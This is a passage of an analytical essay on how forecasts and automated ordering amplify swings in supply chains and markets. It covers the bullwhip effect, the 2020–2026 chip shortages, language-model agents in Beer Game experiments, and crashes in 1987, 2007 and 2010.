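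The studies disagree about whether better information technology has helped. Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification was a third lower after 1995 than before. Seifert and Isaksson (2022) reported no significant fall in their own data between 1976 and 2009. Both periods end before modern machine learning was common in purchasing, so little can be inferred about AI from either result.

We also can't tell from these figures how much of the amplification comes from forecasting. Bray and Mendelson found that about 30 per cent of it came from changes in demand that firms could foresee more than nine months ahead, so last-minute panic isn't the only cause. They calculated each company's orders from its cost of sales and the change in its stock, which counts only goods that arrived. Cachon and colleagues also measured goods received. If a buyer orders 1,000 chips, receives 600 and cancels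 the rest, only the 600 appear. The data therefore leave out inflated orders during a shortage, which is when forecasts might do the most damage.

### Why buyers inflate their orders

Suppose ten shops each need 100 packs, but the roaster has only 800 and shares them out in proportion to orders. If every shop orders 100, each gets 80. If one shop orders 129 while the others order 100, it gets the full 100 it needs and the others get about 78, which gives them a reason to order more too. To get 100 packs, a shop always has to order about 29 per cent more than each of the others, so if extra orders cost nothing, there is no level at which every shop would stop raising its order.

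In Lee and colleagues' model, the shops don't know how much the supplier will have. A shop that orders far too much may receive all of it, and that risk limits how much shops order. Lee and colleagues proved that the shops still order more than they would if supplies were unlimited. The supplier then sees a surge in orders that disappears when the shortage ends.

A forecast can cause this even when there is enough for everyone. Suppose the roaster has 1,000 packs, exactly what the ten shops need, but their software predicts a shortage and each shop orders 130. The roaster can fill only 77 per cent of each order. Every shop receives the 100 packs it needs, but its records show that nearly a quarter of its order never came, which looks like a shortage. A shop that ignored the forecast and ordered 100 would get only 79. Retraining the software on these records would make it predict shortages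 with more confidence, even though its own forecast caused the unfilled orders.

Suppliers can prevent much of this by sharing out scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. This requires sales records from before the shortage, because later records would understate demand, as the airline's did in the spiral-down case. Suppliers can also limit changes to orders. Under one common type of contract that Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount.

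### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Forecasts contributed to the chip shortage. When the pandemic began, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips, and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics firms. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers couldn't get enough chips and had to halt production lines. By acting on their forecast of low sales, they had made it partly true. Ordering too little was enough to start a real shortage, even without inflated orders.

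The evidence that buyers later ordered too much is mostly anecdotal. Seifert and Isaksson reported in February 2022 that supply chain managers had responded to the rebound in demand by double-ordering and overstocking, and that economists partly blamed the bullwhip effect for the semiconductor shortage. In their most specific example, an unnamed manufacturer compared its customers' orders with past sales and with actual use further down the chain, refused the excessive orders, and was able to give all its customers what they needed. This shows that some buyers inflated their orders in this period, but not how many chip buyers did or by how much.

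Other evidence is ambiguous. The US Commerce Department reported in January 2022 that the typical chip buyer it surveyed had less than five days' inventory, down from 40 days in 2019. Those buyers weren't hoarding chips, but they could still have placed duplicate orders that suppliers hadn't yet filled. A glut followed, and in early 2023 the memory maker Micron wrote down its inventory by about $1.4 billion in one quarter. Cancelled duplicate orders could have caused the glut, but so could the fall in computer sales after the pandemic.

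### The memory shortage of 2026

The current shortage of memory chips has a different cause. AI servers are taking most of the output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and manufacturers have moved capacity to the special memory that AI processors need. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, as Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said that its suppliers weren't delivering the full amounts in its contracts, so it was buying the rest on the open market for 30 to 50 per cent more.

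Buyers who receive only part of what they ordered and expect prices to keep rising have two of Lee and colleagues' four reasons to order extra. That is reason to suspect they are doing so, but these reports don't document it. High prices also discourage over-ordering. In the roaster example, asking for more cost nothing, whereas a company that over-orders memory today may have to pay five times last year's price for chips it doesn't need. Apple has reportedly cut its orders of parts for one line of phones after raising the phones' prices.

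Long-term contracts could either discourage inflated orders or encourage them. Han (2026) reports in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* that manufacturers are increasingly using them, and Herbst reports that they already cover more than half of the chipmaker SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. A buyer that must pay for what it orders has less reason to exaggerate. But a buyer that fears being left out may commit to more than it will need in two years, and the chipmaker may build factories to match. Howell (2026) identifies overcapacity as a risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Overcapacity wouldn't by itself prove that buyers had inflated their orders, because honest forecasts of AI demand could also turn out too high.

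No evidence so far shows that AI forecasts made either shortage worse. AI's documented role in the 2026 shortage is as a source of demand for the chips, and people could have caused all the over-ordering in both shortages. The closest evidence is Seifert and Isaksson's remark that some firms had automated their ordering so heavily that they reacted slowly during the pandemic, and staff had to override the software to reroute orders. That problem came from rigid procedures, and the software reacted too little rather than too much.

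### Records that would settle the question

Researchers would need suppliers' records of orders, cancellations and deliveries to measure over-ordering. They would also have to match each buyer's orders across suppliers, because a company that needs 1,000 chips and orders 1,000 from each of three distributors looks like an ordinary customer to each of them. If buyers cancelled a large share of their orders as soon as delivery times shortened, while their own sales held steady, that would be strong evidence the orders had been inflated.

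To find out what AI contributed, researchers would also need the forecast behind each order. In normal times, they could then calculate what a firm would have ordered if its forecast had stayed constant. The amplification due to the forecast would be the variance of the real orders minus the variance of the calculated ones.

That calculation fails in a shortage, because smaller orders from one firm would have changed what its competitors received and then what they ordered. Researchers could instead compare firms that buy the same part from the same supplier, some using AI forecasts and others not. If the firms had similar sales, but those using AI raised their orders more when deliveries slowed and cancelled more when deliveries recovered, the forecasts would be the likely cause. Chipmakers and distributors have the order records and their customers have the forecasts, so the study would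 need data from both.

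## Supply chains run by AI agents

Ordering software could reduce the bullwhip effect because it can keep count of everything already on order, which many people in the Beer Game fail to do. It could also cause new swings in orders if it gives different answers to the same question. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) by putting language models in all four roles of the game.

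Each week, the agent in each role received a short description of its own stock, unfilled orders and latest delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. The four agents ran on the same model but couldn't communicate. Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times and compared the costs with those of 12 cohorts of students at Georgia Tech, more than 100 people in all.

### How the agents compare with people

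Over 20 weeks, the best setup had average costs of 652, 80 per cent less than the students' 3,207. It combined a small model from the Qwen family with a spending limit and shared data on customer demand. Without the limit or the shared data, the same model's costs were 77 per cent lower than the students', and GPT-5 mini's were 33 per cent lower. Older models did badly, with GPT-4o mini's costs more than twice the students' average and Llama 3.3's nearly four times.

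Comparing the agents with the students' average makes the agents look better than they were, because a few teams had very high costs. Long and colleagues left out one team whose costs reached 208,920, but four of the remaining 11 still accounted for three-quarters of the total. The median team's costs were 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142. The best agent setup still cost 62 per cent less than the median team and slightly less than the best team.

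Long and colleagues attribute the gap between older and newer models to reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Costs were 70 per cent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82 per cent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with Llama 3.3. But the paper is inconsistent about which model did best. The main text names Qwen-3 4B, while the detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B, which predates Qwen's reasoning models. If the detailed results are right, the agent with the lowest costs was also one of the least advanced.

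### Identical games, different results

The same agents could do well in one game and badly in the next, although customers bought exactly the same amounts. These are the results for 25-week games:

| Model and setup | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Costliest of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
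| Qwen | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". The term refers to variation in a firm's order for the same week across identical games, not variation in its orders from week to week. With Qwen, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between games, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over time. They appeared even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents must have caused them.

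A simple model shows how small inconsistencies can grow. Suppose each firm orders enough to reach a stock target based on exponential smoothing, and the target slips at random each week with variance s². A slip of one case adds a case to this week's order and removes one from the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2s². Each firm further up multiplies the variance it receives by at least

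Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

and adds 2s² of its own. Here θ is the number of weeks' expected sales in the target, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. For the coffee shop in the previous section, θ is 2 and λ is a third, so Γ is 2.87, as before. The variances of the four firms' orders are then at least 2, 7.7, 24 and 71 times s². If each firm's target typically slips by one case, the factory's orders typically swing by more than eight, even though sales never change. The model assumes that slips are independent and that firms can return stock, and language models needn't follow its ordering rule.

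Costs varied even more between the student teams than between the agents' games. The standard deviation of the teams' costs over 20 weeks was 93 per cent of the average, even without the team that Long and colleagues left out. But the teams were made up of different people, and a company can learn the habits of its own planner. An agent that may respond differently to the same records next time is harder to plan around.

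### Why asking again doesn't help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the orders still varied widely between games. Taking the median answer instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. It overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects goods on the way, so additional answers repeat the same mistakes. That explains the high costs but not why the games differ, since identical mistakes would make every game equally bad. The votes must sometimes come out differently. Suppose a model orders 8 cases 52 per cent of the time and 20 cases the other 48 per cent. A vote among 100 answers would still choose 20 about a third of the time. That order would change everyone's stock, so later votes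 would concern different situations.

### Spending limits and shared data

A spending limit stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order. In the 20-week games, it cut average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen. Over 25 weeks, however, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst game by 45 per cent.

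Long and colleagues set the limit for the longer games at twice total customer demand, which no real company knows in advance. A company that underestimated demand could set the limit too low for its agents to respond to a real increase.

Telling all four agents what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 per cent for Qwen, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility brought GPT-4o mini's reduction to 69 per cent, but the newer models did worse with the extra information than with current demand alone. Data on stocks and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

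The wording of the task also mattered. When Long and colleagues asked agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. In their detailed results, costs rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, although they call the effect on newer models negligible. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that agents told to avoid risk ordered large safety stocks and produced the strongest bullwhip effect, while agents told to be neutral about risk produced the weakest. A company that tells its agent never to run out of stock may therefore be passing larger swings in orders to its suppliers.

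### Training on the whole chain

Reinforcement learning produced the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen play groups of games with random customer demand, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the choices that led to lower costs more likely. When they tested it on the usual demand pattern, the average cost was 40 per cent lower than before, and the worst game cost less than half as much. No order reached 100 cases, although that is a loose limit when customers buy eight a week.

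In the reported results, each agent was rewarded only for reducing its own later costs, although the paper describes the training as based on the cost of the whole chain. Long and colleagues also tried rewarding the agents for the chain's total cost, but this worked less well. The agents did share a single model, which learned from all four positions.

When each role instead had its own model, trained only on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Part of the reason may be that each model was trained on only a quarter of the decisions in every game. Even so, the result gives a wholesaler that plans to train an agent on its own records reason to doubt that its suppliers will benefit.

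### Stronger models still amplify

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared weaker and stronger reasoners in a version of the game where customers buy a random number of cases from 0 to 8 each week. Each combination of reasoners played 32 games of 20 weeks. Orders became more variable up the chain even when all four agents used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. The human results below come from an earlier study at two American universities.

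| Players | Median order variance | Median with shared stock data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first university | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second university | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Customer demand in this game has a variance of 6.7, so even the reasoning models' orders typically varied about twice as much as demand. They still varied at least 30 per cent less than people's orders. The older models' orders varied about as much as those of the steadier group of people. The gap in average variance is much larger, at 29 to 58 for the models and over 1,000 for both groups of people, because a few people placed enormous orders. The models' main advantage was therefore that they avoided extreme orders.

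Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found that language models in nine experiments on business decisions usually reproduced the direction of effects seen in people but often missed how much people's choices varied. The tests used no reasoning models, but they suggest that simulated people would be a poor control group for judging whether AI makes orders steadier.

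Replacing one weaker agent with a stronger one could make the whole chain perform worse. When Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning model at the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that firm's costs fell, but orders varied more and the chain's total cost rose. The stronger agent still gave too little weight to goods on the way, and it was reacting to orders other agents had already distorted. The same upgrade helped modestly at the retailer, which saw real customer demand, and upgrading all four agents clearly helped.

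Sharing stock data reduced the swings in every combination, but Long and colleagues found that it often increased them. The two games differ in demand, instructions and models, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found much larger swings in five models run without extended reasoning. They divided the standard deviation of one firm's demand by that of the firm below it. The highest ratios were 19 and 29, both for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Shared data cut the ratios for Qwen 2.5 from 14 and 23 to about 4 and 11. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, apparently because it copied its partners, so a low ratio doesn't always mean good decisions.

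The studies' results probably differ partly because they used different generations of models. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which kept the game the same, switching to a reasoning model reduced the median variance by 34 per cent for DeepSeek and 40 per cent for GPT. The switch did not eliminate amplification, however, and all these models are now at least a generation old.

In Jiang and colleagues' game, a simple rule that adjusted stock targets to recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. A company can also combine a formula with a language model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested language models, standard ordering algorithms and combinations of the two on more than 1,000 inventory problems, and the combinations did best. People working with AI also earned higher profits on average than people or AI did alone. Those problems test how well someone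 manages stock, not how steady their orders are for a supplier.

### What retailers have measured

Chinese online retailers already use machine learning to order stock on a large scale. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that by October 2025 was managing all the stock that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, over a million product-warehouse combinations. A neural network chooses a target stock level, and the software orders the difference between that target and all existing stock, including goods on the way, which Beer Game players tend to neglect.

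In a 2024 pilot, products under the new system spent 9.5 fewer days in stock, and stockouts fell slightly. Alibaba had picked products with obvious problems for the pilot, and some of them might have improved anyway. After the main release in April 2025, imported products spent one fewer day in stock and domestic products two fewer, with no clear change in stockouts. These later figures come from comparing real results with a simulation of the old software.

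Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report a month-long trial at Alibaba's competitor JD.com, covering 331 snack products. Products in the test group had holding costs 30 per cent lower than similar products managed by the old software, and were in stock more often. Compared with the same month a year earlier, holding costs rose by 4 per cent in the test group and 22 per cent in the comparison group.

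Neither study reports how much the retailer's orders varied. Lower stock doesn't show whether orders became steadier, because a retailer can save on storage by passing swings in demand on to its supplier. Suppose a shop correctly forecasts a promotion and orders 20 packs one week and 200 the next, just in time. It holds almost no spare stock, but the supplier must meet a tenfold jump in orders.

The clearest field evidence on order variance comes from older, rule-based software. Potter and Disney studied the automated ordering system of the British supermarket chain Tesco and identified seven ordering rules. Three of them, which covered 65 per cent of sales by value, caused excessive bullwhip, in which orders vary more than sales. In a simulation, redesigned rules reduced order variability to about 75 per cent of sales variability, so better automation could apparently remove the amplification.

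Staff can also smooth the orders that software recommends. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of product and store, and found that managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones to allow for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the software did not include. Full automation would lose that smoothing unless someone added handling costs to the software.

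Evidence from manufacturers is less direct. UCLA Anderson Review reports that suppliers benefit when manufacturers adopt AI, because better forecasts let the manufacturers plan steadier production. Liu, Fang and colleagues studied digital transformation and the bullwhip effect at 2,159 listed Chinese manufacturers in *Mitigating bullwhip effect in supply chains*. But digital transformation includes much more than automated ordering, so the study can't isolate the effect of having a trained model choose the orders.

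### From four agents to real supply chains

The Beer Game has one product and one firm at each stage, so buyers don't compete for scarce goods. It therefore can't show whether agents would inflate their orders to get a larger share during a shortage, or whether competing retailers using the same model would make the same mistakes at once. The prompt includes the game's name, and the game's usual demand pattern is well known, so a model may be able to predict customer demand before play begins.

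Real supply chains also run longer than the game. Extending the game from 20 to 25 weeks roughly doubled average costs, both for the newer models and for the six student teams with usable results at both lengths. Real chains mix people, formulas and models from different companies, whereas Long and colleagues gave all four roles the same model. One way to study a mixed chain is to put a single AI agent among firms that follow fixed ordering rules, as *EnterpriseBench* (2026) does.

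The experiments are evidence against the view that forecasters can usually ignore their influence, at least where every firm has automated its orders. When sales were constant, the agents caused all the swings they had to deal with. Separate training failed, which weakens the case for letting each firm simply retrain on its own results. Choosing actions by their results worked well when one model learned from the whole chain. Spending limits prevented some costly mistakes without anyone having to identify the faulty decision, and this supports the case for safeguards like trading halts. None of the experiments tested separate forecasts for each course of action.

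A decisive field trial would randomly assign whole supply relationships to have automated ordering at the buyer, the supplier, both or neither. Randomising individual products wouldn't be enough, because a supplier's production depends on its total orders. The trial should last at least a year and compare the variance of the orders each firm places, including those that suppliers can't fill or buyers later cancel, with the variance of final sales. It should also measure costs and stockouts, to check whether steadier orders made customers worse off.

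Nobody can replay a real year 30 times, but researchers could ask the agent for 20 answers before each order, use one and store the rest. The spread of the stored answers would show how inconsistent the agent was, and researchers could simulate the supply chain to estimate how much the differences would have grown. JD.com could take a first step without a new trial, because it recorded daily orders for both groups of products in its experiment and could already calculate whether the new system made those orders steadier.

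## Market crashes in which many traders followed similar rules

In the Beer Game, swings grow as orders pass from one firm to the next, whereas traders in a financial market all see the same price, so those who follow similar rules can react at the same time. Such reactions deepened several crashes long before modern AI. These crashes are relevant to whether AI systems behave more alike than people, because they show what causes similar behaviour and how much harm it can do.

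### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose some traders use models that treat a fall in price as a signal to sell. Bad news lowers a share's price by 1 per cent, and the models sell enough to lower it by another 0.6 per cent. That triggers sales that take off a further 0.36 per cent, then 0.22, and so on. The total fall is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent.

If each 1 per cent fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further m per cent, a 1 per cent shock grows to a total fall of 1/(1 − m) per cent, provided m is less than 1. Increasing m by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, quadruples the total fall from 2.5 to 10 per cent. If m is 1 or more, the selling continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell or other people start buying.

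The size of a crash depends on buyers as well as sellers. Suppose m is 0.9, but each 1 per cent fall also attracts bargain hunters who raise the price by 0.5 per cent. An initial 1 per cent fall then grows to 1/(1 − 0.9 + 0.5), or about 1.7 per cent. Without the bargain hunters, it grows to 10 per cent.

A single fund can't measure m from its own records. If 100 equal funds together produce an m of 0.6, each contributes 0.006, which is too small to detect.

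### Risk created by risk models

A bank can join in this selling without forecasting prices. Many banks use value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of shares that typically move 1 per cent a day, and it wants its losses to exceed $25 million on at most one day in a hundred. If price changes follow a bell curve, the one-in-a-hundred loss is 2.33 times the typical movement, or about $23 million, so the bank is within its limit. If the typical movement rises to 1.5 per cent, that loss becomes about $35 million, and the bank has to sell about $285 million of shares. When many banks do this together, prices move more, and the models forecast still more risk.

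In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define the term as risk that market participants generate and amplify themselves. They compare ordinary risk models to a gambler studying a roulette wheel, whose spin doesn't depend on anyone's bets. They argue that trading is more like poker, because the result depends on what the other players do. Treating markets like roulette does little harm when markets are calm or traders hold varied positions, but it fails in a crisis, when a bank most needs its risk model.

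The later paper *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes actual risk as a fixed point of the mapping from perceived risk to actual risk. This is the 1954 condition for a forecast that comes true, applied to risk. Suppose shares would move 0.4 per cent a day if nobody acted on risk forecasts, and each percentage point of forecast movement adds 0.6 points through the banks' trading. The forecast that comes true is 1 per cent. If outside news raises the 0.4 to 0.6, the correct forecast rises to 1.5 per cent, and the banks' trading accounts for 0.3 points of that 0.5-point increase. The banks' models would be accurate before and after the news, so nobody could tell from the forecasting errors that the banks had caused most of the change.

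Danielsson and Shin mainly illustrate this with London's Millennium Bridge, which wobbled so badly on its opening day in 2000 that it had to close. Whenever the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further. The engineers later found that the movement grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but rose sharply when ten more joined them. Similarly, a market can seem safe until slightly more money follows the same rule.

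Regulators can sometimes relax a rule that would force people to sell. Britain normally required life insurers to show that they could survive a further 25 per cent fall in share prices. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators suspended this test for several weeks because insurers might have had to sell shares to pass it.

### October 1987 and portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a computer-based strategy that American pension funds adopted in the 1980s. It imitated a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a fund wants to protect 100 shares, each worth $100, against any fall over the next year. If share prices typically move 20 per cent a year and interest is ignored, the standard option formula tells the fund to keep 54 shares and hold the rest in cash. If the price suddenly drops to $90, the fund should keep only 33, so it sells 21 shares,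 whatever it expects the price to do next.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, traced the start of the crash to Wednesday 14 October 1987. That morning, the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and interest rates rose. Members of Congress also proposed to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, so the shares of likely takeover targets collapsed.

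Around midday, portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Other traders then bought the cheaper futures and sold the shares in the index to profit from the price difference, which pushed share prices down too. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 45 points in an hour and 95 points over the day, ending near 2,400.

By Friday's close, the market had fallen about 10 per cent in three days. Danielsson and Shin report that the hedging models called for about $12 billion of sales over those days, but that the funds had sold only about $4 billion. Many funds adjusted their holdings just once a day to save on trading costs. Judging by the task force's figures, the remaining $8 billion was about as much as the New York Stock Exchange had traded on Wednesday.

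Hedge funds, some pension funds and investment banks expected the portfolio insurers to sell, so they sold first. This lowered prices and made the insurers sell more. On Monday 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. A few mutual funds, whose investors were withdrawing money, sold about $900 million. The Dow fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall.

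The insurers sold under a rule, without forecasting lower prices. But the rule depended on an unstated forecast that buyers would be available at close to the current price. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity", which vanished when "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once". The illusion had also helped raise prices before the crash, because pension funds that felt insured bought more shares. The institutions that sold first did forecast that the insurers would have to sell, and this forecast was self-fulfilling.

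But portfolio insurance can't be the whole explanation. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets and found that all of them had fallen in October 1987, 19 by more than a fifth. The American market fell less than most, although portfolio insurance was used mainly in the United States. Some of the other markets may have been reacting to New York, but several in Asia fell steeply on the Monday of the crash before New York opened.

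The insurers also sold little compared with the size of the market. Even the $12 billion of sales required under their models was less than half a per cent of the value of American shares. Hayne Leland, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, and Gerard Gennotte responded to this point in 1990 with a mathematical model in which mechanical sales have a large effect if other investors mistake them for a sign of bad news, and a much smaller one if everybody knows the reason for them. Ordinary put options trade publicly, so their prices show how much protection investors want. Portfolio insurance had no such public prices, so buyers on Monday couldn't tell how much selling was still to come.

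Nobody can calculate m reliably for 1987. The models required about $1.2 billion of sales for each 1 per cent fall. If each $1.2 billion of sales lowered prices by 0.6 per cent, m would have been 0.6. But prices were also reacting to news and investors' fear, and the trading records don't separate these effects. The evidence shows at most that mechanical selling made the fall in American prices faster and deeper than it would otherwise have been.

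### A formula that first fitted the market and then didn't

The option formula that portfolio insurers used was the Black–Scholes–Merton formula, published in 1973. For a call option, the right to buy a share at a price K after a time T, it gives the price

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share's price, r is the interest rate, σ is how much the share's price typically moves in a year, and N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. N(d₁) is the fraction of a share that a trader needs to hold to match small movements in the option's price. For the pension fund above, it is 0.54. The formula assumes that prices move without sudden jumps and that traders can buy and sell at any moment, at no cost and without affecting the price.

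When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, option prices often differed from those given by the Black-Scholes formula. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo explain how traders' use of the formula helped make it more accurate. Traders looked for options that were cheap or expensive by its standard, and their buying and selling moved prices towards it. Trading also became cheaper and easier, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. In 1987, the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics" (quoted in MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds*, 2003).

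The close fit ended with the crash that October. According to the economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein, that Monday's fall in index futures had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under the formula's assumptions. Since then, traders have paid more for protection against large falls than the formula gives when the same σ is used for every option. For instance, with a σ of 20 per cent and no interest, the formula gives a price of $1.19 for the right to sell a $100 share for $80 in a year's time. If traders pay $3.53, the formula can match that price only with a σ of 30 per cent, even though the prices of options to trade the same share at $100 may still match a σ of 20 per cent.

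*Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, uses that term for cases where using a model makes the world less like the model. Its main example is the 1987 crash. The option-pricing formula assumed that hedging wouldn't move the share price, but so many funds hedged with it that they did move the price. A company that checked the formula against option prices in the summer of 1987 would have found a good fit, just as an airline that had spiralled down would have found its forecasts accurate. The change in option prices doesn't prove that hedging caused the crash, because investors who had just seen a 22.6 per cent fall would have paid more for protection whatever had caused it.

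### August 2007 and funds with similar positions

Traders who borrow to make the same bet can force one another to sell, even when none of them follows a rule like portfolio insurance. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) made large profits in the 1990s by betting that the prices of similar bonds would converge. As Danielsson and Shin recount, its success attracted imitators, whose trading shrank the profit on each bet. The funds then borrowed more to keep their returns up. When some of them closed their positions in 1998, the others lost money, lenders demanded more collateral, and more funds had to sell.

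Something similar happened in August 2007 to quantitative share funds, which used statistical models to predict which shares would do better than others. They bought the shares they favoured and bet against the rest, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful funds had the worst losses in their history, even though the S&P 500 index ended the week slightly higher.

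Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to sell quickly, possibly because a lender demanded collateral after losses elsewhere. To see the effect on similar funds, they simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and betting against those that had just done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost 6.85 per cent over three days, from 7 to 9 August, then regained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. Its average daily return had fallen from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, so a fund needed to borrow far more to make the same profit.

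A hypothetical fund shows why borrowing mattered. It has $100 million of its own money, holds $400 million of shares it favours and has bet $400 million against others. If the favoured shares fall 2 per cent and the others rise 2 per cent, the fund loses $16 million and has $84 million left. To bring each side back to four times its own money, it has to sell $56 million of the favoured shares and buy back $72 million of the others. These $128 million of trades worsen the losses of any fund with the same positions.

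In a follow-up study using transactions data, Khandani and Lo identified two bursts of this selling, from 10.45 to 11.30 am on 1 August and from the opening of trading until 1 pm on 6 August. In the version published in 2011, they also report that a simulated market-making strategy was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. They infer that market makers began to withdraw on 8 August, which removed buyers just when the funds needed them.

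The funds held similar positions because they had made similar forecasts about which shares would do well. They sold because of their limits on borrowing and losses, not because of the forecasts. If anything, the favoured shares looked better value after each fall. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday missed most of Friday's rebound.

This explanation rests on simulations, because the funds' trades are secret and nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first. Bad news that affected all the favoured shares could also have lowered their prices, and credit markets were already in trouble that summer. The rebound is the best evidence against bad news as the cause. Prices often recover once forced selling stops, but they don't usually recover within a day if they fell because companies are worth less. The recovery wasn't complete, and Khandani and Lo later found that the disruption began in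 July and lasted until the end of the year.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect the shares it held against a fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. This time the company used a program that sold them in about 20 minutes, "without regard to price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*.

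The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts that the market had traded in the previous minute. High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also come from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then raise volume to 30,000 in this way, the program sells 2,700, three times as many, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

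The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their report found that high-frequency traders, firms whose software holds positions for seconds or minutes, bought some of the first futures contracts from a large sell order and then began to sell them. In 14 seconds shortly after 2.45 pm, these firms traded about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. One of the report's lessons, reprinted in *SEC-CFTC issues report on May 6, 2010* (2010), is that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

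In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They classified only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and found that these accounts' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. A 2011 version of the paper concluded that the high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. Both findings can be true because these firms never hold many contracts for long. That is harmless on a normal day, when somebody else soon buys the contracts, but when one seller has 75,000 to sell, firms that each want to hold a few hundred can only pass them on.

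The selling program did not forecast prices. High-frequency traders do forecast prices a few seconds ahead, and those who sold because they expected a further fall helped cause it. These traders were alike mostly in how small a position they were willing to hold, and their forecasting models could have been quite different.

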